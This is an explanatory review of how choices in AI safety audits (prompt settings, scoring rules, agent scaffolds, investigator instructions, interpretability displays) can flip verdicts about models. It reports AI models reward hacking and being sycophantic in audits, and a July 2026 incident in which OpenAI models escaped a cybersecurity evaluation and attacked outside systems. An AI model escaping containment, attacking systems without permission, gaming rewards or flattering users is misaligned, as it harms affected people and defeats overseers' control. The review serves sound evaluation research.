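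The team varied four settings. They used four prompt templates, from a bare question to an instruction to think step by step, and included zero, three or five worked examples. They either always took the model's most likely next token or sampled tokens at a "temperature" of 0.3 or 0.7, where a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. For scoring, the software either extracted an answer from the model's written reply or compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers.

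Probability scoring involves no random sampling, so it has only 12 configurations, while written answers have 36, for a total of 48. CrowS-Pairs works only with probabilities, so it has only those 12. Across the three models and five benchmarks, there are 612 cells, each holding one model's score on one benchmark in one configuration.

For two models A and B, Li and colleagues define a flip rate:

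$$\rho_{\text{flip}} = \frac{\min(N_A, N_B)}{|C|}$$

Here $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of configurations in which A and B, respectively, score higher, and $|C|$ is the total number of configurations, including any ties. If A scores higher in 30 of 48 configurations and B in the other 18, the flip rate is 18/48, or 0.375. An auditor who picked one of the 48 at random would have a 37.5% chance of finding that B scores higher. A rate of 0 means the order never reverses, and the maximum of 0.5 means the configurations split evenly.

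On every benchmark, at least one pair of models switched order. The table shows the highest flip rate for any pair and how many of the six possible rankings of the three models appeared.

| Benchmark | Configurations | Highest flip rate | Rankings seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.479 | 5 |
| BBQ | 48 | 0.438 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 0.354 | 5 |
| XSTest | 48 | 0.292 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 0.250 | 3 |

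On XSTest, someone could have chosen settings to produce any of the six possible rankings, using only settings with some precedent in published work. Only one of the six depends on the temperature of 0.7, which is not a standard setting for these benchmarks.

The flip rate doesn't account for the size of a lead, so a one-question lead counts as much as a fifty-question lead. The three models were also fairly close, with XSTest scores of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.76 averaged over all configurations. Models this close swap ranks easily, and a model that was far safer than the others would presumably lose its lead much less often.

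Some of the reversals happen because the two scoring methods measure different things. On TruthfulQA, all 12 configurations with probability scoring ranked the three models identically, but the counts imply that, for one pair of models, at least 23 of the 36 configurations with written answers gave the opposite order. An auditor who had settled on probability scoring could have varied the prompt and the examples, seen no change in the ranking and concluded that it was solid, without testing whether it depended on the scoring method.

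Pass thresholds can be just as fragile. Mistral's TruthfulQA scores ranged from 0.373 to 0.695 across configurations. The model failed in every configuration with a threshold of 0.7, but passed in exactly half of them with a threshold of 0.5, where the verdict depended entirely on the settings. An auditor who sets the threshold before seeing any scores cannot know whether it will fall inside that range.

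Choosing a different software package can also change the test. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 through LM Eval, Inspect and HELM, a harness from Stanford, with nominally identical settings. The scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. On TruthfulQA, LM Eval compared the probabilities of the full answers, HELM joined each answer to the question and ranked the results, and Inspect compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Each package also drew its own sample of 300 questions. The gap therefore does not show which package is better, but an auditor who sees "TruthfulQA" in a menu could easily assume that it is the same test in every package.

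All of these results come from small models. Except in the comparison of packages, the team also quantized the models, storing their weights at lower precision so that they would fit on a consumer graphics card. When the team repeated 54 cells at higher precision, the ranking stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons, so quantization probably doesn't explain most of the reversals. They did not test closed models, agents, or attempts to trick a model into misbehaving. They also chose the settings by hand, so a flip rate of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of real evaluations would disagree with the rest. The published figures come from a second run, done after a code review found eight bugs, including one that cut the question off the end of long prompts.

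### Multiple choice or open answers

Gringras tested larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, using the versions available in February 2026. The main study has 60,112 scored evaluations on four benchmarks, which cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and unnecessary refusal but not dangerous capabilities.

In a smaller experiment, five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. On the sycophancy questions, 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open answers resisted the user's opinion. Open answers also scored higher on BBQ (99.2% against 94.3%) and TruthfulQA (85.0% against 79.3%), but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. An auditor therefore can't correct for the format by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

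The format also changed which model looked best. With multiple choice, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often, at 57%, compared with 42% for Opus. With open answers, Opus led by 75% to 60%. One possible reason is that multiple choice shows the model a flattering answer it would otherwise have to come up with itself.

These gaps of roughly 5 to 20 points may not come from the format alone, because the grading also differed. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers and compared them with a key, while a judge model graded the open ones. In practice, an auditor chooses the format and the grading method together, because open answers need a person or a model to read them and multiple-choice answers usually don't. The samples were also small, with 70 questions on sycophancy and 30 from TruthfulQA.

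### Choosing a scaffold

In the main study, Gringras compared direct questions with three agent scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator. In the second scaffold, another copy of the model criticises a draft answer before the first copy finalises it. These two scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which is within the 2-point margin that Gringras had declared negligible in advance. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%.

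In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits a question into sub-questions, answers each one separately and combines the results. Most of the benchmark questions were multiple choice, and splitting them tended to remove the answer options. Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold and found option markers in 75 of them at the start. After the split, markers appeared in none of the 150 first sub-questions, 3 of the 148 second ones and 5 of the 125 third ones. The model received the complete question again only when it combined the answers.

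Putting the options back into the prompts recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models on 200 questions, but none of it for Llama 4. The repaired prompts also told the model to consider the options, so that instruction may explain some of the recovery. Even so, a sizeable part of the apparent loss of safety probably came from changing the question.

The averages hide large differences between models. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Opus's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. The critic scaffold appears harmless on average, but with it, accuracy on BBQ questions whose answer was clearly in the text fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. An auditor who read that two of the three scaffolds make little difference, and chose one of them for convenience, could still badly misjudge a particular model or behaviour.

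Gringras built most of the test software with the help of Opus, which was also one of the models tested. Leaving Opus out of the results reduces the map-reduce loss to 5.6 points, so the main result still holds. But nobody has yet repeated the study with independently built software.

Scaffolds can matter more on tests of ability. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) collect examples of one model scoring very differently in different scaffolds, which they call harnesses. GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in CORE-Bench with a scaffold made for that benchmark and 6.7% with a general-purpose one. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 12% of the tasks in a coding benchmark with one scaffold and 2% with another, though that benchmark had only 50 tasks, so the difference is six tasks against one. Still, an auditor who tests for a dangerous ability with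 a poor scaffold may wrongly conclude that the model lacks it.

A scaffold can also change how often a model misbehaves. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and attacked outside systems. OpenAI then built a test of how readily its models attack systems without permission. Gertler and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks could fall by more than a factor of 100 when OpenAI replaced its research set-up with the scaffold and standing instructions of a real product. This is the developer's own figure for a single test. If it holds up, the two rates could both be correct, and an auditor would need to know which situation they were judging before choosing the scaffold.

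Gertler and colleagues propose publishing every score with a versioned description of the scaffold, including its tools, memory and permissions. Li and colleagues propose a similar card for evaluation settings, but admit that people can still game it by choosing which settings to report.

### A scoring rule that reversed the findings

Gringras had planned to measure refusals with a judge model, but an earlier version of the paper used a keyword search. The two methods agreed poorly on the 11,622 relevant answers, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

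The choice of scorer changed four of the study's five exploratory findings. Keyword search scored DeepSeek's boundaries as "softening" by 14.2 points, but the judge model scored a 3.6-point change in the other direction. A 28.6-point drop in agreement between conditions disappeared under the judge model, and the rate at which information appeared to leak between steps of a scaffold fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. Only the finding that map-reduce reduced unnecessary refusals largely held up, at 13.7 points instead of 15.3. Gringras attributes the differences to keyword search's tendency to misclassify an agent's long-winded reasoning as partial compliance.

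A second judge model agreed with the first on about 95% of the answers Gringras used to compare them. This agreement makes the judge more trustworthy than the keywords, but the two models could share the same mistakes, and no human re-graded the answers.

### What the investigator agent is told

In automated audits, the auditor also chooses what to give the investigator agent. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested this choice with Petri in *Audit tools of the trade*. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as investigators, and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets. The investigators looked for reward hacking, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions hidden among ordinary tasks. All of them received a description of the behaviour, and some also received either a real codebase to use as inspiration or transcripts of the target model on a benchmark for similar behaviour.

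The table shows average reward hacking scores on Petri's scale from 1 to 10. Three judge models scored each audit, and nearly every figure is an average over 20 audits.

| Investigator and target | Description only | With codebase | With transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok on DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok on Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

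When Grok investigated itself, it looked almost free of reward hacking with the codebase but got close to the worst possible score with the transcripts. The codebase had no clear effect when GPT-5.6 Sol was the investigator, but those scores were already near the bottom of the scale, so they could not have fallen much further.

The transcripts came with the abstract of the benchmark's paper, which explains how the benchmark tempts models to cheat on impossible coding tasks. When Slater and colleagues repeated the audits with the abstract but no transcripts, most of the improvement in scores remained. The investigators had apparently benefited less from seeing the target's habits than from reading an explanation of what to look for and how to provoke it. An auditor who writes the behaviour description influences the results in the same way, perhaps without realising how much a few sentences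 can affect them.

The effect of the transcripts also depended on how the auditor framed the behaviour. When Slater and colleagues ran another set of audits with the reward-hacking instructions that Kissane and colleagues had written at Anthropic, the transcripts did not raise the scores. Real codebases, now drawn from a library, still lowered the scores for three of the four pairs. When the judges answered yes or no, as in Kissane and colleagues' original experiment, neither the transcripts nor the codebases had a statistically clear effect. A yes-or-no scale doesn't distinguish mild from blatant cheating, which may be one reason why Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in hacking when they made their audits more realistic.

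For sycophancy and harmful compliance, neither the codebase nor the transcripts had a consistent effect. For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol was the investigator, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's average sycophancy score from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. The results for harmful compliance are incomplete because GPT-5.6 Sol's safety filter blocked its audits when it didn't have the codebase.

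None of these scores is known to be correct. A high score can mean that the investigator found a real weakness or that it practically invited the target to cheat. Slater and colleagues suggest that scores may have fallen because the codebase limited the investigator's inventiveness, or because the target behaved better when the scenario seemed real. The judges rated the scenarios as more realistic in the two pairs whose scores fell, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. The team advises auditors to run small pilots with several investigator models before relying on a result. All the audits involved coding, and no humans checked the judges' scores.

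### When the outputs change the question

An obvious remedy for bad early choices is to postpone them until some outputs are available. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) shows why auditors might need to do this. It presents EvalGen, an interface that suggests criteria for grading a language model's outputs and writes code or prompts for a model judge to apply them. Meanwhile, the user grades a sample of outputs by hand, and EvalGen keeps the code and prompts whose results best match those grades.

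In a qualitative study, researchers noticed that users changed their criteria as they graded outputs, and called this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade, but grading helps them work out what their criteria are. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs a user had seen, so the user could not have written them beforehand. The study did not involve safety audits and does not show how often drift occurs. But an auditor looking for an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour has at least as much reason as these users to learn from the first transcripts.

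Gringras found that the questions originally chosen to measure sycophancy were factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism. If Gringras had kept to the plan, the study would have presented a test of factual knowledge as a test of sycophancy. Gringras added a test of sycophancy and kept the old questions as a control, to see whether the scaffolds disrupted ordinary recall.

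An evaluator who is free to revise choices can try several settings, report one, and support almost any conclusion, given 48 configurations and six possible rankings on XSTest. This can happen without dishonesty, because people naturally keep looking for mistakes until a result seems right.

### Pre-registration and specification curves

Pre-registration protects against this kind of selective reporting. Researchers deposit a dated plan in a public archive before they collect data, and readers can later compare the plan with what the researchers did. Gringras registered the hypotheses, the scoring rules, the main statistical model and the 2-point margin for a negligible effect.

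A registered plan makes later changes visible, though it doesn't prevent them. In a table of deviations from the plan, Gringras lists five that remain in the final study, including the wrong token limit and an extra model, and marks four others as resolved. The plan also didn't prevent the switch to keyword scoring, but it named the judge model as the intended scorer, so readers can see that Gringras did not pick the judge after comparing the two sets of results. On a smaller scale, Li and colleagues fixed the settings and the flip rate in advance and disclosed that they had chosen the pass marks of 0.5 and 0.7 after seeing the results.

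Pre-registration alone still commits the auditor to a single guess. To avoid this, the auditor can use a specification curve, which means listing the reasonable options for each choice, running the analysis with every combination and plotting the results in order of size. Marks below the plot show which options produced each result, so a reader can see whether the conclusion depends on any particular option.

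In the main curve, Gringras varied three choices: whether to use all four benchmarks or leave out one of two particular ones, whether to do the same with the six models, and whether to count unreadable answers as unsafe or drop them. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. On the multiple-choice questions, the choice about unreadable answers changed Gemini's result under ReAct from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 0.6.

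Map-reduce reduced safety in all 18 combinations. The odds of a safe answer were 0.51 to 0.73 times the odds without a scaffold, and the difference was statistically significant every time. A broader analysis varied nine choices across five models, for a total of 384 combinations. Safety fell significantly in 233 of the 256 combinations that included map-reduce. The critic scaffold's effect was much less stable. It lowered safety slightly in the main analysis but improved it significantly in 74.2% of the relevant combinations in the broader one, although any one of those analyses would have looked like a clear answer if published alone.

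Using the two methods together partly resolves the conflict between fixing choices in advance and learning from the data. An auditor can register a list of acceptable options before the run, without guessing which is best, and then report the results for all of them. If all the results appear in the same plot, the auditor gains nothing by singling out the most flattering one afterwards.

A researcher still has to list the choices to vary. Gringras identified 29 in advance and planned between 1,000 and 2,000 combinations, but one of the two published curves varies only three choices and the other only nine. The share of combinations that agree is also not the probability that the conclusion is true, because the combinations all reuse much of the same data and a researcher can pad the list with near-duplicates.

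The cost of new runs also limits the method. The 18 combinations in the main curve are all reanalyses of answers that Gringras already had. Varying the answer format, the scaffold or the behaviour description requires new runs, and these choices produced some of the largest differences. Li and colleagues needed 1,764 runs to cover four settings with three small models. An auditor testing an expensive model before a release date will probably have time and money for only a few configurations, and should use them to vary the choices most likely to reverse the verdict.

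A specification curve also can't include a criterion that nobody has thought of yet. An auditor can therefore treat the first batch of transcripts as a pilot, revise the criteria while reading it, then register them and apply them to fresh transcripts. If the auditor needs to revise the criteria again after reading the new transcripts, they can record the change and grade every transcript under both versions.

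## How displays of a model's internals are misread

The scores discussed so far come from what a model wrote or did. Interpretability displays use labelled features and graphs that are meant to show what happened inside the model. An auditor could look up a feature labelled "deception", see that it stayed at zero throughout a conversation, and conclude that the model was being honest.

Whether that conclusion is sound depends on how the software found the feature, labelled it and tested the label. Researchers have mostly studied this by measuring the tools. The few participants in these studies were interpretability researchers and PhD students, not safety auditors.

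Convincing but misleading pictures of a model's internals are an old problem. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the maps. With some methods, the maps barely changed and still traced the outline of the object, much as a simple edge detector would. They looked like sensible explanations even though the network could no longer classify anything.

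### From activations to features

As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To build a feature display, researchers usually pick one layer, run a large collection of text through the model and save that layer's activations. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used layer 31 of Google's Gemma-2-9b, a layer that produces 3,584 numbers per token. A display built this way leaves out the other layers, so a concept missing from it may still be present elsewhere in the model.

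A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained separately from the model, then rewrites these numbers as a sum of features. If $x$ is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. The autoencoder learns the numbers in $W$ and $b$ during training, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. Each entry of $f$ gives the strength of one feature. Kim and colleagues' autoencoder had 16,384 features, and typically fewer than 1% of an autoencoder's features are active (above zero) for a given token. The second equation is the decoder, which adds the active features together to produce $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$.

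Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, give a common training objective, in which the autoencoder minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the error in the approximation. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, and $\lambda$ sets how much that total counts. Without the second term, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token, too many for a person to interpret.

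The approximation loses some of the model's activity, and a list of active features doesn't show what is missing. A reader can easily mistake the list for a complete record of the layer's activity.

The second term also encourages gaps in what the features detect. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. On a passage about algebra, it lowers the second term by activating only the algebra feature. The mathematics feature is then inactive on algebra, though nobody could tell this from its name. Researchers call this "feature absorption". An auditor who saw the mathematics feature at zero could wrongly conclude that the passage had nothing to do with mathematics.

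### Choosing the examples

A new feature is identified only by its position in a list. To find out what it responds to, the software runs a collection of text through the model and picks out passages where the feature is strongest.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons and combinations of neurons in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often shared an obvious theme, but the theme seemed to change when the researchers used a different collection of text. Someone who saw only one collection would have been confident about what the neuron meant. Sparse autoencoders are partly an attempt to separate concepts that share a neuron, but their displays still depend on which texts the researchers chose.

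Some newer tools also show weaker activations. For each feature, Kim and colleagues took five passages from each of four bands of activation strength. This gives a fairer picture of when the feature fires, meaning that its value rises above zero. However, the feature fired in every passage shown, so readers cannot tell how often it stays at zero in similar passages.

Displays also cut passages short, so a reader could find a clear pattern in the snippets that isn't what triggers the feature. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) asked five PhD students to try SAEfarer, which shows the token where a feature is most active and a few tokens on either side. The students commonly asked to see the whole text. A feature can depend on earlier words that the snippet leaves out, so it may not fire in the same way if a user pastes the snippet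 into the tool's test box.

### Writing and scoring the label

A language model then receives some of the passages, usually with the triggering words marked, and writes a short label. The label replaces twenty or so varied passages, and readers may treat it as a definition.

People also mislabel features when they work from examples. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) checked their labels for addition features by running every addition problem with numbers below 100 and recording when each feature fired. They found many mistakes. For example, they had thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Features related to refusal or deception can't be checked this completely, and the team expected their labels for those features to be worse.

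A wrong label can also hide a feature from searches. The software in Yan, Liu and colleagues' *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) finds features by comparing a search term with the features' labels. If an auditor searches for "deception" and the relevant feature is mislabelled, it won't appear, and the auditor may conclude that the model has no such feature.

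The software tests a label by giving it to a language model and asking which passages, or which words in them, activate the feature. The more accurate the answers, the higher the label's score. The passages usually come from the same collection as the examples used to write the label, so cases missing from the examples can be missing from the test too. Dugan and colleagues imagine a feature that activates on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the collection, the label will probably be just "Tom", and it will get a perfect score.

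In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some labels into exact search patterns and compared the matches with the features' behaviour. About half the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

The choice of comparison passages can hide the same problem. Kim and colleagues, like many others, used random passages in which the feature did not fire. Suppose a feature labelled "mathematics" fires on only half of all mathematical text. Few random passages are about mathematics, so the label will still separate them well from the passages where the feature fires, and it will score highly. The software would have to include mathematical passages where the feature did not fire to expose the problem.

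Kim and colleagues tested how well scores alone could sort 233 features that experts had already inspected. They compared the results with reference judgements of what, if anything, was wrong with each feature. An automatic rule that used only the scores approved 58% of the features that had no coherent pattern and correctly identified only 10% of them. Three interpretability researchers using the DECODE interface each identified between 67% and 87% of these features.

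The researchers also approved fewer of the well-explained features, 55% to 75% compared with 84% for the automatic rule. The rule's cut-off was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 that guessing gives, so a higher cut-off would have let fewer bad features through. One of the developers made the reference judgements with help from a language model, and many of the features were included because they were hard to classify. The result therefore doesn't mean that 58% of all incoherent features would pass.

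A high label score is still some evidence that a label is good, but it doesn't measure how much the feature misses. Dugan and colleagues used features to build detectors of AI-written text and calculated how much each feature mattered to a detector. To check these calculations, they had a language model rewrite documents to remove one feature at a time and measured how the detector's output changed. When they kept only features with label scores above 0.7, the calculated importance matched the measured effect more closely in all six comparisons. In one, the correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.80.

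### Features that miss their own concept

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured a feature's sensitivity, which is how often it fires on text similar to the text known to activate it. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 example passages without a label, and the model wrote ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity was the share of new passages on which it fired.

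They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features, built for the small model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Eight features had a sensitivity of zero, meaning they did not fire on any of the new passages, even though each had a clear set of examples and a label that passed the usual test with a score above 0.9.

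The test passages may explain three of the eight, because they began immediately with the words meant to trigger the feature, and a feature may need some earlier text before it fires. Poor imitation by the language model that wrote the passages, a possible cause of the other low scores, explains little of the low sensitivity. Annotators, who included at least one of the researchers, compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with real examples for that feature, without knowing which kind they were looking at. They rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated the feature.

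Most features had high sensitivity. The average was between 0.85 and 0.87 in the autoencoders with a million features, and between 0.92 and 0.94 in those with about 65,000. Larger autoencoders can represent finer concepts, which makes them attractive to an auditor looking for a particular kind of misbehaviour, but their features more often fail to activate when they should.

These averages cover only the features that were easiest to test. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that often failed to fire on their own examples after the software had shortened those examples to about 20 tokens. These two filters removed 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders. In a separate set of 112 smaller autoencoders, average sensitivity was 0.98 with the second filter and 0.83 without it. Part of that gap comes from shortening the examples and may not reflect real insensitivity.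 But a feature that an auditor cares about, such as one for an unusual form of deception, could easily be among those that nobody has measured.

### What a silent feature shows

Sensitivity matters most when a feature is silent, meaning that it stays at zero. Suppose an auditor believes there is a 20% chance that a concept is active in the model during a passage. The feature has a sensitivity of $s$ and a 1% false-alarm rate, which means that it fires in 1% of passages where the concept is inactive. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the concept is active even though the feature is silent is

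$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{0.2\,(1-s)}{0.2\,(1-s) + 0.8 \times 0.99}$$

If the feature has a sensitivity of 30% and the concept is active in 200 of 1,000 passages, the feature misses 140 of those 200. It also does not fire on 792 of the 800 passages where the concept is inactive. The concept is therefore active in 140 of the 932 passages where the feature does not fire, or 15%. Seeing that the feature did not fire lowers the auditor's estimate only slightly, from 20% to 15%.

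| Sensitivity | Probability that the concept is active if the feature is silent | Probability if the feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 88% |
| 86% | 3% | 96% |
| 95% | 1% | 96% |

The middle row is close to the average that Tian and colleagues found in their largest autoencoders, so 30% is worse than typical. The prior and the false-alarm rate are only illustrations.

The last column changes much less than the one before it. When the feature with 30% sensitivity fires, it is nearly as reliable as the one with 95%. A display of passages where a feature fired will therefore look good for both, and even an auditor who checks those passages carefully won't learn which feature is reliable when it doesn't fire.

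Checking more passages does less to make up for low sensitivity when misses have a common cause, as they often do. If misses were independent, ten passages in which the feature stayed inactive would bring the probability of deception below 1%, even with 30% sensitivity. But if a different feature activates instead whenever the model deceives someone about money, the first feature will stay inactive however many conversations about money are checked.

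A feature with high measured sensitivity may still miss instances of the concept named in its label. Tian and colleagues tested features on passages that closely resembled known examples, but an auditor wants to know whether a feature responds to the concept in whatever form it appears. A feature labelled "deception" may also respond to stories about liars without showing whether the model itself is lying.

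### Faults that appear only between features

Some faults show up only when features are compared. One expert in Kim and colleagues' study compared a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", with another that fired on "state". The first apparently covered every such word except "state". Each feature's label described its examples correctly, so a page about either one alone would have given the expert no reason for doubt. Such arbitrary splits seemed rare. In their sessions, the three experts found between 18 and 57 affected features out of 16,384.

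Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during". They found no feature that was active in all twelve, although many features seemed to stand for saying a particular word. An auditor who monitored one such feature would have missed some of the cases.

Some tools draw a map on which similar features should appear close together. Yan and colleagues point out that UMAP, a common method for making these maps, distorts distances because it compresses thousands of dimensions into two. In their example, two features about music albums were each other's nearest neighbours in the original data, but the map distorted the distance between them. An auditor who selected a cluster on such a map could leave out a feature that belongs in it. Yan and colleagues added a second view that links features by their original distances, but did not test whether it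 helps users.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce an answer. Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, replaced part of a model with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of certain model components instead of reconstructing activations. Each graph covers a single prompt and has nodes for the tokens, the active features and the likely outputs. Lines between the nodes show how strongly each node contributed to the next.

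Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the tools for open models, with an interactive viewer on the website Neuronpedia. It described the tools' graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps, but several design choices can make a partial account look complete.

An attribution graph is built from a copy of the model with some parts replaced. For an 18-layer research model, this copy chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the difference between the two back as "error nodes". The graph's output then matches the model's exactly, but this is not evidence that the graph has found the right mechanism, because the correction forces the match.

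An error node feeds into other nodes but has no inputs or meaning of its own. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, the model refused. In the graph of that refusal, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed features related to refusal, but nobody could trace what had activated them, which is what a safety auditor would want to know.

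The second is pruning. A full graph can have millions of lines, so the software removes nodes that contribute little to the output. Ameisen and colleagues measure what remains with a completeness score, which reflects how much of the input to important nodes comes from features that are still in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, different pruning thresholds gave these results:

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
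|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The graph with 27 nodes is much easier to read but explains the least. Of the four graphs, it would probably be the most convincing to a reader who saw only one. The default is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves 30% of this measure unexplained.

Researchers then group nodes by hand into "supernodes", because even a pruned graph is hard to follow. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the team put all three in one supernode. Grouping can also hide ambiguity. A supernode for Michael Jordan included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name, and the label doesn't show this.

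Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of features, but no method covered all the cases they needed. They did not measure how sensible their groups were and left readers to judge. Their simplified diagrams also omit parts they considered necessary but boring, such as features that recognise a maths problem. They deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, so a pruned graph's completeness score doesn't apply to a diagram drawn from it.

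Even before pruning, the graphs leave out other parts of the model's computation. They treat the model's attention, which determines which earlier tokens it draws on, as fixed and don't explain it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the tokens after "(B)" but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when it recognises a name, so an invented answer may result from the suppression of a feature that the graph doesn't show.

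The graphs contain some accurate information about the original model. When the researchers suppressed features in that model, the effects on other features correlated at 0.72 with the influence the graphs had predicted. The predictions were much less accurate for features many layers later. In the case studies, the researchers usually suppressed whole groups of features and chose the layers where this had the largest effect, which made the test lenient. They treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses to test by experiment, so an auditor who skips the experiments is relying on untested hypotheses.

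### Is the method or the interface at fault?

One student who tried SAEfarer thought the tool "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs". On this view, the faults are in the autoencoders and transcoders, and no interface can fix them.

A clearer display would not have fixed the problem in several of these examples. Better colours or captions would not have made the 2018 saliency maps depend on the classifier's weights. No display can recover what set off the refusal in the scrambled request, because the transcoder never captured it. In Kim and colleagues' study, 43% to 46% of the features had been classed as having no coherent pattern by the end of each expert's session. An inaccurate classifier made most of these judgements, so the percentages are rough. But all three experts agreed that the lack of a coherent pattern was the main type of failure, and better labels would not help with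 features that have nothing coherent to describe.

In other examples, the display left out necessary information that was available. SAEfarer could have shown the whole text around a snippet. The fault in the "sta" feature became obvious once the display showed the feature next to its neighbour. Anyone drawing a map of features had access to the original distances between them.

The order in which a display presents information can also affect how experts read it. One of Kim and colleagues' experts read the summary of the labels before the example passages. For one feature, the summary was "missing", and the expert searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label. The expert later noticed that phrases such as "citation omitted" fitted the label and reversed the decision, and did the same with two other features. The two experts who read the passages first did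 not show this problem. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one person, but a display could put the passages first without any change to the autoencoder.

Low sensitivity is a fault of the method, but the interface affects how much harm it does. If the display shows "sensitivity 30%" beside a feature's label, an auditor can work out that there is still a 15% chance the concept is active when the feature doesn't fire. If the display shows only a label score of 0.9 for the same feature, the auditor may take its failure to fire as proof that the concept is absent. The second display has a hidden dependency, because the meaning of a zero activation depends on a number that isn't on the screen.

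The same reasoning applies to attribution graphs. The software already calculates a completeness score, so a viewer could export the score with the graph. It could also draw error nodes and pruned connections as visible gaps. Simplified diagrams would first need a new measure, since none of the existing scores covers them.

A display can only show errors that somebody has measured. Before Adebayo and colleagues ran their test, a designer had no error rate to put beside a saliency map. Most features in the largest autoencoders still have no sensitivity figure. The display should mark these "not measured", because readers could take a blank space to mean that there is no problem. A completeness score can also mislead, because it doesn't penalize a graph for leaving attention unexplained. The graph for the multiple-choice question could score highly yet omit how the model chose its answer.

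These studies also don't show that auditors would use the figures well. Experiments with other explanation tools have found that extra information doesn't always improve people's judgement. Imperfect features can still be useful, and have helped investigators find behaviours that others had deliberately trained into a model. When a feature fires in that kind of search, the investigator can follow it up with other tests. An auditor who wants to declare a model safe has to rely on features not firing, so they first need to know how sensitive those features are.

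## What people conclude from explanations and reasoning traces

An auditor can miss a fault even when the evidence is on the screen. To find out when this happens, researchers show people a model with a known flaw and an explanation of how it works, then ask what they conclude. Most of the models made predictions from tables of facts about people, such as their age and education, and the participants were data scientists or members of the public, not safety auditors.

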